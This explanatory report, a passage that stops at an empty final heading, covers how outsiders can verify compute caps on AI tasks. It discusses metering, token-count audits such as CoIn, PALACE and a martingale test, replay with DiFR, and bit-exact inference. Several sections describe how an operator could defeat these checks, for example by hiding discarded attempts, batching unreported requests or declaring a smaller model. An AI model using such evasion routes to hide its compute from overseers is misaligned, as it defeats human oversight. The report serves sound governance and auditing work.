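# Verifying a compute cap on an AI task: metering, attestation and what an outsider can check

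## What a verified spending cap requires

A large language model writes its output in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and each token takes a round of arithmetic on specialised chips. Using a finished model this way is called inference, as opposed to training, which produces the model. The amount of inference needed for a single question and answer is small and fairly easy to estimate. It is much harder to estimate for an agent, a system in which the model plans, calls tools such as a web search or a command line, reads the results and repeats the cycle, sometimes for hours.

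A compute cap is an upper limit, in some unit, on the compute a system may use for one task. The operator runs the model and the chips and must keep to the cap, and an outside verifier wants to know whether it did. A meter, which may be software or hardware, counts what the task used. The operator usually owns the meter too, so a verifier with no other evidence has only the operator's word.

### Who might want a cap verified

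Customers have the most obvious reason to want a verified cap. An unattended agent can make another hundred needless web fetches or retry a failing test all night, and Avilla (2026) notes in *Budgets*, a guide for developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models, that without a ceiling the customer finds out from the invoice. A company's board may be in a similar position if it approves a research programme on condition that no automated run exceeds a certain size, then depends on its own engineers to report whether any did.

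Policymakers increasingly treat the cost and compute of developing a model as proxies for what it can do and what harm it might cause, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025). But a model can do more without further training if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, and a limit on training compute does not restrict this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed hardware mechanisms, finds methods for governing inference "almost entirely absent" from the literature.

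States face the most demanding version of the problem. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), verifying an agreement between states detects violations, deters them, and lets a compliant state show that it complies. Sometimes states will not agree without it. Governments accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention only after negotiators had spent decades solving the verification problem. The paper also describes a tension that exists in less demanding cases: the evidence needed to verify compliance (what ran, on which machines, for whom) is often what the operator has good reason to keep secret.

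### Units, and an example

A cap needs a unit, and six are in common use:

- Tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads and writes, including any hidden tokens, such as reasoning steps, that the customer is not shown.
- A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and is the usual unit for amounts of computation.
- Chip time is the number of chips at work multiplied by how long they work, as in chip-hours.
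- Elapsed time is what a clock on the wall shows between the start of the task and its end, however many chips are running.
- Money is the price of the resources used, at some stated tariff.
- Energy is the electricity that the hardware draws, in joules or kilowatt-hours.

One example will serve throughout. Suppose that an operator agrees to a cap of 200,000 output tokens on a task, using a dense model with 30 billion parameters. The parameters are the numbers that training has fixed inside the model, and "dense" means that the model uses all of them for every token. A common rule of thumb puts the work at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, which gives

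2 × (30 × 10^9) × 200,000 = 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP.

Nvidia rates its A100 chip at 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second for the 16-bit arithmetic that such models commonly use. Dividing the task's compute by that rate gives about 38 peak-seconds, where a peak-second is the computation one chip could do in one second at its rated speed. In practice, chips run below that speed, often far below it when generating text, so the task would take an A100 longer than 38 seconds.

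This illustrative example leaves out the compute used to read the prompt and the compute used for attention, the step in which the model relates each new token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. On a long agentic task, both add a significant amount of compute.

It also shows that the units are only loosely related. If the operator substituted a dense model with 300 billion parameters, the task could stay within 200,000 tokens and use ten times the FLOP. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem with cost and compute in development. Data written by people is expensive but needs no computation, while machine-generated data is cheap but needs a lot, so a developer who faces a limit on only one of cost and compute can use more of the other. They recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute.

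Even a cap set in a single unit, such as tokens, needs a rule for what to count. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Task budgets* gives the example of a three-turn agent run in which the customer's software resends the whole conversation each turn. The software sends about 20,820 tokens in total, but the budget counts 19,000, because it includes what the model generates and each tool result once, and ignores the resent copies. Both figures are correct, so if a cap specifies only "tokens", the operator can choose between them.

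### Why an upper bound is hard

The statement to verify is "no more than B was spent on task T". If the task consisted of n model calls with costs c₁ to cₙ, the statement is

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B,

and a verifier who wants to rely on it needs three things. Accuracy means that each cost is right. Completeness means that no call is missing from the sum. Attribution means that each call belongs to the task under which the operator has entered it.

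A log might record ten calls of 20,000 output tokens each, exactly 200,000 in total. The log is inaccurate if one of those calls produced 35,000. It is incomplete if the operator made an eleventh call and never recorded it. If the operator measured the eleventh call correctly but recorded it under another task, attribution has failed and the cap is still broken. Ansari reports a much larger version of this from a game-theoretic analysis by the research organisation RAND. The training run of the language model BLOOM, at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory pass as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP each, all below a threshold that the whole run would exceed.

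Most evidence about computing addresses only accuracy. If the verifier checks all ten calls in the log, perhaps by running them again, and finds every figure correct, it has learned that the operator spent at least 200,000 tokens. More evidence of the same kind cannot turn this lower bound into an upper one, because each confirmed call can only raise it. Harack and colleagues describe the general asymmetry that one can show something exists by producing it, but to show it does not exist, one has to deal somehow with every place where it might be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds the same division into its framework for treaties, with one goal of checking that declared uses of compute are what the operator claims and a separate goal of checking that there are no undeclared uses.

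A set of machines can do only so much computation in a given period. If the verifier knows that amount and can confirm that most of it went to other work, the remainder is the most the operator can have spent on T beyond the record. This is known as compute accounting. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the operator argues that too few unverified chip operations are left over for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) has the operator add up verified records of every workload until the total FLOP matches the capacity of the data centre.

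A single A100 provides 3,600 peak-seconds in an hour, and the cap on the task in the example is 38. To rule out a second task of the same size, the verifier would have to account for about 99% of that chip's hour. With 1,000 chips, the unexplained share would have to fall to about one part in 94,000. Even an honest operator's records would not match the chips' activity that closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that during training chips often repeat operations to save memory, and so perform more than the workload strictly requires. The method also covers only the machines that the verifier knows about. It is suited to detecting large violations, and Baker and colleagues accordingly limit their study to the use of thousands of chips for several months.

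### Two kinds of lie

Providers usually charge by the token, so a dishonest provider gains by over-reporting, which means stating more tokens than the model produced. Customers who audit their invoices look for this. An operator under a compute cap is instead tempted to under-report, stating less compute than it used.

Verifying a cap requires different evidence from verifying a bill. An operator can support a bill for 200,000 tokens by producing them, since it only has to show that at least that many were generated. Producing tokens cannot prove compliance with a cap of 200,000, because the operator has to show that no more were generated. A test designed to flag inflated counts will pass an operator that exceeds the cap and reports too few tokens. Much of the research on auditing token counts grew out of billing disputes, and its results apply to caps only where the method can also detect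 undercounting.

Under-reporting need not involve a false number anywhere. Casper and colleagues give the case of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its widely quoted budget of $6 million. By their account the company made V3 partly by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and the $6 million leaves out the compute that went into training the other model, DeepSeek-R1. The figure may be perfectly accurate for what it covers. It makes the project look cheap because of where somebody drew the line around "the project", and a task has edges at least as vague. (Does a failed first attempt count? Does the work of a second model that checks the answer?)

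An operator sometimes has reason both to overstate and to understate its usage, which may help the verifier. A provider that sells a capped task by the token wants to show high usage on the invoice and low usage in its report to the regulator, so a regulator who can see both can compare them. An operator that runs the task for itself issues no invoice, so this check is unavailable in the case that would worry a board or a foreign state most.

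### Stopping at the limit, or checking afterwards

A system can enforce a cap while the task runs, by stopping it when the count reaches the limit, or somebody can check the total afterwards. Commercial platforms already offer enforced caps. With Anthropic's *Session budgets*, a customer sets a dollar limit on one agent session. The platform continuously prices the session's tokens, web searches ($10 per 1,000) and running time ($0.08 an hour) at public list rates, and pauses the session when the total reaches the limit. OpenAI's *Spend limits* apply monthly to a whole organisation or project, so they can cap a single task only if it has a project to itself. OpenAI also separates alerts, which send a message and let traffic continue, from hard limits, which block further requests.

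Some budgets are only advisory. Anthropic describes its task budgets as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model receives a countdown and uses it to pace its work, but may exceed the budget if it is in the middle of something. The platform does enforce a limit on output tokens, but only for each request, and a task may contain any number of requests.

Sessions can also exceed hard limits. Anthropic checks a session's budget between model requests, so a request that starts under the limit runs to completion, and a session capped at 50 cents can end up costing 53. A session may run several agents, each in its own thread, and each thread can overshoot by one request. This is harmless when requests are small compared with the cap. If the 200,000-token cap worked this way, with four threads and requests of up to 64,000 tokens each, the total could reach nearly 456,000.

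A tighter approach limits the worst case before the task begins. In the preprint *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) treat a job as a set of steps, each with a limited number of attempts, where a late failure may send an earlier step back to be redone. They prove that the total number of attempts cannot exceed the sum of the steps' attempt limits multiplied by R + 1, where R is the number of these repairs allowed per run. With three steps, four attempts at each and two repairs, the maximum is 36 attempts. If each attempt may produce at most 5,000 output tokens, the job cannot exceed 180,000, and anyone can calculate this from the settings before the job starts. The harness (the software around the model that issues its calls, runs its tools and decides when it stops) also enforces its spending ceiling during an attempt. It holds back a reserve so that an agent cut off at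 the limit can still write a handover.

This is a real upper bound, but the verifier still has to know that the operator ran this harness with these settings, and that nothing relevant ran outside it. Settings can mislead even the people who wrote them. When Bhardwaj and colleagues applied their own instrument to their paper, they found six cases of a bound that was declared in a readable place but enforced nowhere. Anthropic's session budgets raise similar but simpler questions. The customer can raise or remove a session's limit at any time, so a verifier would need the history of the limit as well as its final value. And when a customer sets a budget on a deployment, which starts sessions automatically, each new session gets the full amount, so a task spread over five sessions has five times the cap. Anthropic is also both the operator and the party that runs the meter. A regulator worried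 about Anthropic could not accept that arrangement, though a customer worried about runaway agents probably could.

### Self-reported figures, and who might cheat

Existing regulation does not yet address these questions. Ansari reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, and found that all three rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above a threshold, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. The United Kingdom evaluates models by voluntary agreement with their developers. None of the three jurisdictions has an independent technical means of checking that reported figures are correct, that developers have disclosed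 every relevant run, or that nobody has split or restructured work to stay under a threshold. These gaps correspond closely to accuracy, completeness and attribution.

These gaps are also in the easier problem. The thresholds apply to training, and 10^25 FLOP is about 800 million times the size of the capped task in the example. Outsiders have some hope of noticing a training run that large because it needs a great many chips and a great deal of electricity, but they will not notice a task that uses 38 peak-seconds.

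How good the evidence has to be depends on who might want to defeat it. Ansari argues against treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and sorts adversaries by what they can do to hardware in their possession. Commercial actors, who want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties, will mostly attack a system's logic, by altering weakly protected firmware or rearranging workloads so that a classifier mislabels them. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive jurisdictions can add selective physical attacks, such as working out secret keys from a chip's power consumption or disturbing its voltage as it checks a licence. States can edit a chip's circuits in a specialised laboratory, but this is impractical for thousands of chips, so Ansari thinks the greater danger from states is a backdoor inserted at the factory, which would affect a whole production run.

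Ansari sets different standards for companies and states. For companies and other non-state groups, he considers protection good enough when cheating costs more than complying. For states, he would settle for protection that ensures tampering leaves traces an inspector can later find, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of civilian nuclear sites. He had training and chip controls in mind. For a cap on one task, the commercial case looks harder than his scheme suggests, because cheating costs so little. An operator that wants another 100,000 tokens can leave the meter alone and send the extra calls to a different machine, or buy the tokens from another provider under another name.

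## Reported token counts and statistical tests of them

### What a usage report contains

Commercial language model services return a short usage report with each answer, and for most customers this is the only evidence of how much computation the request used. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the report for a word problem given to o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The report lists 130 input tokens, none of them cached, and 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning tokens and the other 326 went to the customer.

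Input tokens make up the prompt given to the model. Cached tokens are input tokens that the provider has processed recently and whose intermediate results it has kept, so they need little further computation. Reasoning tokens are working notes that the model writes before its answer. Providers usually hide these notes, partly because a competitor could train its own model on them, but charge for them as output.

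All these figures come from the provider's own meter, and they can go missing even when no one is dishonest. According to *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, the final usage message may never reach the customer if their software cancels an answer that is still arriving. The customer's tally then falls short of the tokens billed. A harness that enforces a cap by adding up usage reports would let the task exceed the cap by the missing amount.

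### What a customer can recount

A customer with the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can recount the prompt it sent and the answer it received. An honest report should show at least as many input tokens as the customer counts. It may well show more, because providers routinely add instructions that the customer never sees. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used token counts on third-party services to detect such hidden instructions.

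The cached share of the input is harder to check, since only the provider knows which tokens it cached. Cached tokens usually sell at a discount, so a provider that wanted to overcharge would understate them. An operator trying to evade a compute cap would overstate them by reporting newly processed input as cached.

Recounting the output is less exact, because the same text can divide into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "Morocco" as a single token or as the three tokens "Mor", "oc" and "co". But a model that wrote the text must have generated at least the smallest number of tokens from its vocabulary that can spell it out. In the o4-mini example, this lower bound would be near 326 tokens, about 11% of the output the provider reported.

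A recount cannot include hidden reasoning, discarded samples or internal calls. Discarded samples are whole answers that the provider generated but didn't return, perhaps because it made several and chose the best. Internal calls are those the provider's software makes while producing a result, such as messages between agents dividing up a job. The o4-mini report has a line for reasoning but none for discarded samples or internal calls.

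Agent services may not report tokens at all. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper calling for audits of hidden operations, lists what several of these services charged for. Manus sold 1,900 credits for $19 a month, enough for two or three complex tasks, and Firecrawl priced its research service by the number of web addresses it analysed. Customers cannot convert either unit into tokens.

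### How much stays hidden

The position paper also gives the ratio of reasoning tokens to answer tokens for four OpenAI models of the time. It was 25.0 for o4-mini, 25.4 for o3, 38.7 for o1 and 46.3 for o3-mini, so customers could not see between 96% and 98% of the output. *Token Budgets* puts the number of hidden tokens at 5 to 50 times the number of visible ones for reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

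Because these ratios are so high and variable, an outsider can learn little from the length of an answer about whether the operator kept to a cap. Suppose that a task under the 200,000-token cap ends in 5,000 visible tokens. The total would be about 130,000 tokens at o4-mini's ratio, which is within the cap, and about 237,000 at o3-mini's, which is over it. Knowing the model isn't enough, because the ratio also varies for the same model. The single o4-mini report above had a ratio of 8, a third of the position paper's figure for that model, which would make the total only 45,000.

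Anthropic took a partial step towards openness with Claude Opus 4, which returned its full reasoning to the customer in encrypted form. Sun and colleagues call this a significant advance. If a customer keeps the encrypted copies, an auditor with the key could recount the tokens later. This too would yield a lower bound, since the copies cover only the reasoning that the provider chose to return.

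The position paper proposes two alternatives to such disclosure. The provider could commit to a record of its hidden tokens, which an auditor could then sample, or the customer could predict how many hidden tokens a request should have needed. Members of the same group, at the University of Maryland, built a system of each type.

### CoIn: committing to hidden tokens

*CoIn*, short for "counting the invisible" (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes an audit in which a trusted third party checks the number of reasoning tokens without reading most of them.

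1. The auditor chooses an embedding model, a program that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. The provider cuts the hidden reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. It then gives every token a fingerprint, made of the embedding of the token and the embedding of its block.
2. The provider hashes each fingerprint, which means computing a short code that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data. It hashes these codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single code remains. This arrangement is a Merkle tree and the last code is its root. Once the auditor has the root, the provider cannot alter a token in the record without the change showing.
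3. The customer picks some of the blocks, 30% of them to begin with. In each, the provider reveals about a tenth of the fingerprints, with the codes needed to recompute the root. A match confirms that those tokens were in the record when the provider committed to it.
4. Two small neural networks score relevance. One judges whether the sampled tokens belong in their block, the other whether the block bears on the answer. Without this step a provider could commit to filler and pass.
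5. If the scores are too low, the customer picks another block. If the blocks run out before any verification has passed, the auditor flags the provider, and the customer may ask to see the reasoning itself.

Sun and colleagues took their data from the public reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They used five datasets, two on mathematics and one each on medicine, code and general reasoning, and held back 1,000 examples from each for testing. They then padded the reasoning in five ways, from random tokens to passages that resembled real reasoning.

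When the padding was three times as long as the genuine reasoning, the better of CoIn's two decision rules caught up to 94.7% of cases on average. When only 10% of the tokens were forged, the figure fell to 40.1%. The CoIn paper acknowledges that the method is weak against small inflation, but argues that a provider then has less to gain.

The tests also burden honest providers. The network that compares blocks with answers misjudged about 12% of genuine blocks, and the one that compares tokens with blocks misjudged about 17% of honest samples. With 256-token blocks, an honest provider had to expose 38% of its blocks on average before it passed. A large language model given the network's failures for a second opinion misclassified 36.7% of the real blocks. Part of the difficulty may be that some genuine reasoning has little to do with the answer it leads to, as the paper suggests.

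### Predicting the length of the reasoning

A commitment requires the provider's help with each audit. Wang and colleagues designed PALACE for customers to run alone, from the prompt, the answer and the usage report. It estimates how many reasoning tokens the model used to produce a given answer.

The lengths of the prompt and the answer are not enough for this. The position paper had tried a simple neural network on those two numbers, and in each of four subject areas fewer than 30% of its estimates came within 25% of the truth. PALACE uses a small language model, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, which reads the prompt and the answer themselves. To train it, the provider must release a set of examples that include the full reasoning. The estimator writes out some reasoning of its own about how hard the problem looks, then gives a number, and the training procedure rewards it according to

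reward = max(0, 1 − |estimate − true count| / true count).

An exact estimate scores 1, and an estimate that is off by the full true count scores 0. Wang and colleagues trained a separate add-on for each subject area, and a small classifier picks which one to load based on the prompt. The auditor flags a report if its count is too far from the estimate. A large number of flags or a large cumulative difference over many requests suggests that the provider is inflating its counts.

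The researchers tested PALACE on four collections of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it. They scored an estimate as correct if it fell within 33% of the true count. One of the 1.5-billion-parameter estimators was correct 88% of the time for general questions, 64% for mathematics, 60% for medicine and 58% for code. Errors partly cancelled when the estimates were added up, and the estimated total for a whole collection was off by 5% to 17%.

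That margin may be good enough to question a monthly bill, but it is wide for a cap. If PALACE estimates 200,000 tokens and that counts as correct by the 33% standard, the true figure could be anything from about 150,000 to 299,000. In mathematics, more than a third of the estimates miss that standard. The tests covered reasoning behind single answers, whereas an agent's task may involve dozens of calls whose outputs the customer never sees.

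### A running test of reported counts

CoIn and PALACE deal with text that the customer cannot see. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) deals with text the customer can see. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so a dishonest provider can report "Morocco" as three tokens when the model generated one. The paper's auditor needs access to the model's next-token probabilities, meaning how likely each possible token was at each point. Anyone can compute these for a model with published weights. For a proprietary model, a regulator would have to demand access, and the paper cites a provision of the EU's AI Act that allows authorities to obtain the source code of high-risk systems.

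The auditor sends the provider a prompt and gets back an answer and the tokens that supposedly make it up. It then estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. It has the model regenerate the answer a random number of times, about seven on average, blocking every token that would depart from the text, and counts the tokens in each version. Blocking changes how likely the model is to produce each tokenisation, so the auditor weights each count by how likely the model was to produce that version without blocking. It then combines the counts using a method proven to be correct on average.

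Let E be the reported count minus this estimate. A single E proves little, because an honest model sometimes uses more tokens than its average. The auditor therefore keeps a running score M, which starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

new M = old M × (1 + λE).

The auditor is like a gambler who bets a little on each answer that the report will be too long, with λ setting the size of the bet. If the provider is honest, E averages zero, so the expected value of M after the next answer equals its present value, which makes M a martingale. M starts at 1, so as long as 1 + λE never falls below zero, an honest provider's M has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor flags the provider when M passes 20, and can stop or continue at any point without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

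Suppose λ is 0.07, the paper's value for one of its models, and the provider adds three tokens to every answer. Without random variation, M grows by a factor of 1.21 with each answer and passes 20 at the 16th. With one extra token per answer, the factor is 1.07 and M passes 20 at the 45th.

The experiments simulated providers serving three small open models, from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, with prompts drawn from a set of 4,000 that people had put to chatbots on a public comparison site. The test never flagged an honest provider in 150 audits per model, each using up to 100 prompts. The dishonest providers split one, two or three tokens per answer, either at random or with some care to keep the result plausible, and the test caught them within about 70 answers. An auditor can also run the test on reports that customers saved in the past, so a provider that starts reporting honestly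 when the audit begins can still be caught for earlier overcounting. But the test covers only visible text, so a provider that reports every visible token correctly and invents its reasoning tokens would pass.

A provider can also secretly make its model more long-winded and then bill correctly for every token. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this padding by putting each question twice, once as it stands and once with an added push towards a longer answer. An ordinary service writes much more the second time, while one that already pads its answers has little room to lengthen them. In trials with four open models, the average detection rate was 85.1%. The test found signs of padding in seven of 15 commercial services, which the paper does not treat as proof of deliberate manipulation. The paper also cites audits of commercial gateways, which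 resell access to models, that found bills deviating by up to 62.8%. Unlike falsely reported tokens, padding counts towards a compute cap, because the model really generated the extra tokens.

### Evidence from the party under audit

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest provider could defeat such auditors, inflating token counts without detection by an average of 1,469% against CoIn and a net 50.85% against the martingale test. The detection rates in the original papers therefore describe providers that cheat in the ways the tests were designed to catch.

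Hoque and colleagues argue that any audit, whatever its design, is vulnerable if its evidence comes from the party under audit. The provider controls the model, the tokenizer and the run, so an auditor who receives only the provider's records can check whether they agree with one another but not whether they match what happened on the chips. Hoque and colleagues want token counts tied to evidence that the provider does not control, and they name attested hardware, re-execution by a third party, and cryptographic proofs of the computation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) applies the last of these to hidden-token billing. Hoque and colleagues evaluated only three systems, and they do not claim that a robust audit based on the provider's records is impossible.

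### Whether the tests would catch under-reporting

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* defines inflation as reporting a quantity greater than the actual one, and the papers on CoIn, PALACE and the martingale test give no detection rates for under-reporting. The answers here are therefore inferences from how each test works, not experimental findings.

The martingale test, as published, would miss under-reporting completely, because its alternative hypothesis covers only providers that report too many tokens. If an operator reports three tokens too few for each answer, E averages −3 and, with λ at 0.07, M falls to 0.79 of its previous value with each answer. After 16 answers, M is about 0.02, which is further below the threshold of 20 than an honest operator's score would be.

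In principle, an auditor could fix this by running a second score with the sign of the bet reversed, so that it grows when reports are too short. Hoque and colleagues suggest a two-sided test, though their aim is to expose providers that mix low reports with high ones. They warn that it would need careful calibration to avoid accusing honest providers.

Even a well-calibrated version of the martingale test would do little to help enforce a cap. The tokens an operator reports must still spell out the text it delivered, so it can understate the count only down to the shortest possible tokenisation of that text, which the customer can compute without statistics. An operator would have to hide a large overrun outside the visible text, where the test does not apply.

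CoIn applies to hidden reasoning, but it establishes only that the tokens in the record are genuine and relevant. Suppose a model reasons for 29,000 tokens and the operator builds its Merkle tree over only 10,000 of them. Every fingerprint the auditor samples will match the root, because the omitted tokens were never in the tree. The relevance scores should hold up too, because the remaining tokens are real reasoning about the right problem. The scores might even improve if the operator left out the digressions, because much genuine reasoning looks irrelevant to the answer. CoIn can therefore support a claim that the model produced at least 10,000 reasoning tokens, but it can't establish an upper bound.

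Of the three, only predictive auditing has some power to detect reports that are too low. PALACE compares the reported count with an estimate, and the count can be above or below it, although Wang and colleagues describe a flagged report as potentially inflated. If the estimate for that answer were near 29,000, a report of 10,000 would look suspicious.

A smaller lie would probably go undetected. An operator that reported 23,000 tokens instead of 29,000 would be about 20% low, well within the usual error of a single estimate. Over thousands of requests the errors partly cancel, so a steady 20% shortfall might show in the total. But an auditor checking a cap on one task has only that task's requests, which won't number in the thousands. The estimator is also trained on examples from the operator, who could leave out long pieces of reasoning to bias its estimates downward. When the operator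 is under a cap, that would be a reason to have somebody else choose the examples.

### Ten answers, one report

Omitting whole attempts is simpler than falsifying a count. Suppose the cap is again 200,000 tokens, and the operator wants the best answer it can get to a hard question. It runs the model ten times. Each attempt uses 29,000 tokens for reasoning and 1,000 for the answer, a ratio within the range that the position paper gives for OpenAI's models. The operator delivers the best attempt and reports the usage for that attempt alone.

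The operator has generated 300,000 output tokens and exceeded the cap by 50%. The report shows only 30,000, or 15% of the cap, even though every figure in it is correct.

A customer who recounts the answer finds 1,000 visible tokens, as reported. That is about what the model would use for that text, so in the martingale test E stays near zero and M near 1. Under CoIn, the operator commits to 29,000 reasoning tokens, a little over a hundred blocks of 256. These tokens are all genuine and lead to the delivered answer, so CoIn should pass them as often as it passes any honest record. PALACE estimates the number of reasoning tokens behind one answer, so if it works well, its estimate will be near the reported 29,000. A more accurate estimate would therefore give stronger support to a figure that omits nine-tenths of the spending.

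None of these tests covers the other nine attempts, because each starts from an answer the customer received or a record the operator supplied. In the terms of the previous section, they test accuracy, but the failure here is incompleteness. Signing the records does not solve the problem either. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* that a bill can omit one genuine receipt (a signed record of a model call) and count another twice.

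The discarded attempts may still be detectable from the quality of the answers. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a certain kind of problem at each independent attempt, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 97% of the time. An operator that can recognise the successful attempt will therefore solve far more problems than its model would in single attempts. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* proposes measuring accuracy on known problems to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model, and a verifier could use the same measurements to look for a service that performs too well. It would need its own copy of the model for comparison, and enough problems of known difficulty to rule out luck. It would also have to exclude innocent explanations, such as a better prompt. At best, the verifier could show that the operator habitually uses more tokens than it reports, but not that it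 exceeded 200,000 tokens on a particular task.

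## Re-running the model and cryptographic proofs of inference

A verifier that can check the computation itself doesn't have to rely on the operator's meter. It can re-execute the declared calls on hardware it trusts and compare the results, or it can ask the operator for a cryptographic proof, which anyone can check without running the model. Either way, the verifier is trying to establish that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular prompt. It can then calculate the compute used from the size of the model and the length of the text, as in the example of the 30-billion-parameter model.

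### Replaying a call with the same seed

For each new token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and the software around the model picks a token based on the scores, usually with some randomness. The randomness comes from a seed, a number that a computer expands into the same series of random-looking values every time. A verifier who re-runs the model with the operator's weights (the model's parameters), prompt, settings and seed should therefore get the same text.

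*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. The name is short for "divergence from reference".

1. The operator hands over the prompt, the output tokens and the seed.
2. The verifier feeds the whole text through its own copy of the model in one pass. This is often three to five times faster than generating the text, because the verifier already has every token and can process them in parallel.
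3. At each position, the verifier calculates logit + T × noise for every possible token. The noise comes from the seed, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The operator's model should have picked the token with the highest result.
4. If the operator's token is the same, the position scores zero. Otherwise it scores the difference between the two tokens' results, up to a limit.
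5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with what honest machines produce.

The verifier always continues from the operator's tokens, not its own, so one disagreement does not throw off the rest of the comparison.

In tests with three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, over 98% of tokens typically matched exactly. The rate ranged from 95% to 100% across honest set-ups with different chips and software. However, a high match rate is only limited evidence of an honest set-up. Models compressed to 4-bit numbers still matched at 92% or 93% of positions. Output from the wrong seed matched at 76% to 85%, because at many positions one token is so likely that almost any seed will select it.

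The size of the mismatches is more informative. With 300 tokens, the average score ranked a batch from a 4-bit model above an honest one more than 99.9% of the time. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the text at 8-bit precision, required 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues expect batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to be enough for most purposes, but the result applies to the batch as a whole. The 200,000-token task in the example is easily large enough to test on its own, but one short call within it is too small.

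If a customer turns the randomness off, the seed stops mattering, so anyone can already test services that run open models. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. Two gave results consistent with what they advertised and three diverged further, but two of those three were using an older template for formatting prompts, which probably explains much of the difference. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions but doesn't by itself prove cheating. A dishonest provider could also pass this test by running the proper model only when the randomness is off.

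Replay requires the weights and the full text, including any hidden reasoning, so for a proprietary model it has the same access problem as the martingale test.

If the task passes the check, the verifier knows that the declared model produced the declared tokens, so 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP is about right for those tokens. An operator that secretly used a model ten times larger would probably fail the check, although the DiFR experiments tested only compressed and misconfigured versions of the declared model.

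The test checks the choice of tokens, which matters here. Some other replay methods compare activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. They are much more sensitive, and the version in *DiFR* can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. But they show only that the model could have processed the text. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a provider could produce the text by any means, then run the declared model over it and record the activations. This wouldn't save a provider money, since it still has to run the full model. But an operator under a cap could gain a lot by writing the answer with a large model, passing the finished text through a small one, and declaring only the small one.

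### Why honest replays differ

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and stores 1,000. If it adds another 4, it still stores 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and stores 1,010.

An AI chip does billions of additions per token and divides them among many units working in parallel. How it divides them depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. Dividing them differently can change the totals slightly, and a slight change can affect which of two nearly tied tokens comes out ahead. All the later text may then be different. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one prompt 1,000 times on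 a large Qwen model with no randomness in the sampling and got 80 different answers.

A verifier has to tolerate these differences or it will accuse honest operators. If it accepts a 98% match, 4,000 of the 200,000 tokens in the example can differ. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) warns that an operator could exploit this tolerance by modifying its software to run extra, unreported requests in the same batch as the declared ones. Any effect on the declared results would look like ordinary rounding.

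Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that most of the slack is avoidable. In his experiments on Nvidia chips, the same set-up gave results identical to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were some routines for compressed weights, which add numbers in whatever order the chip finishes computing them. For everything else, an exact replay needs a record of the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator split the model across chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step.

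The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips. In a test on one attention layer with 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. So far, the program has imitated only one small dense language model, Qwen3-4B.

Exact replay can also reveal some undeclared work. If a server processed twelve requests together but the log lists only eight, the extra four may change how the software divides its sums. The declared results would then not match a replay with a batch of eight.

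This works only under some conditions. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results. Batch size had no effect when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some operators also use software designed to give the same result at every batch size, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does for its V4 models. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software whose rounding depends on whatever the verifier wants to know. Even then, the operator could run the extra requests a second later, or on another machine, without changing the declared results.

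### Auditing a sample of calls

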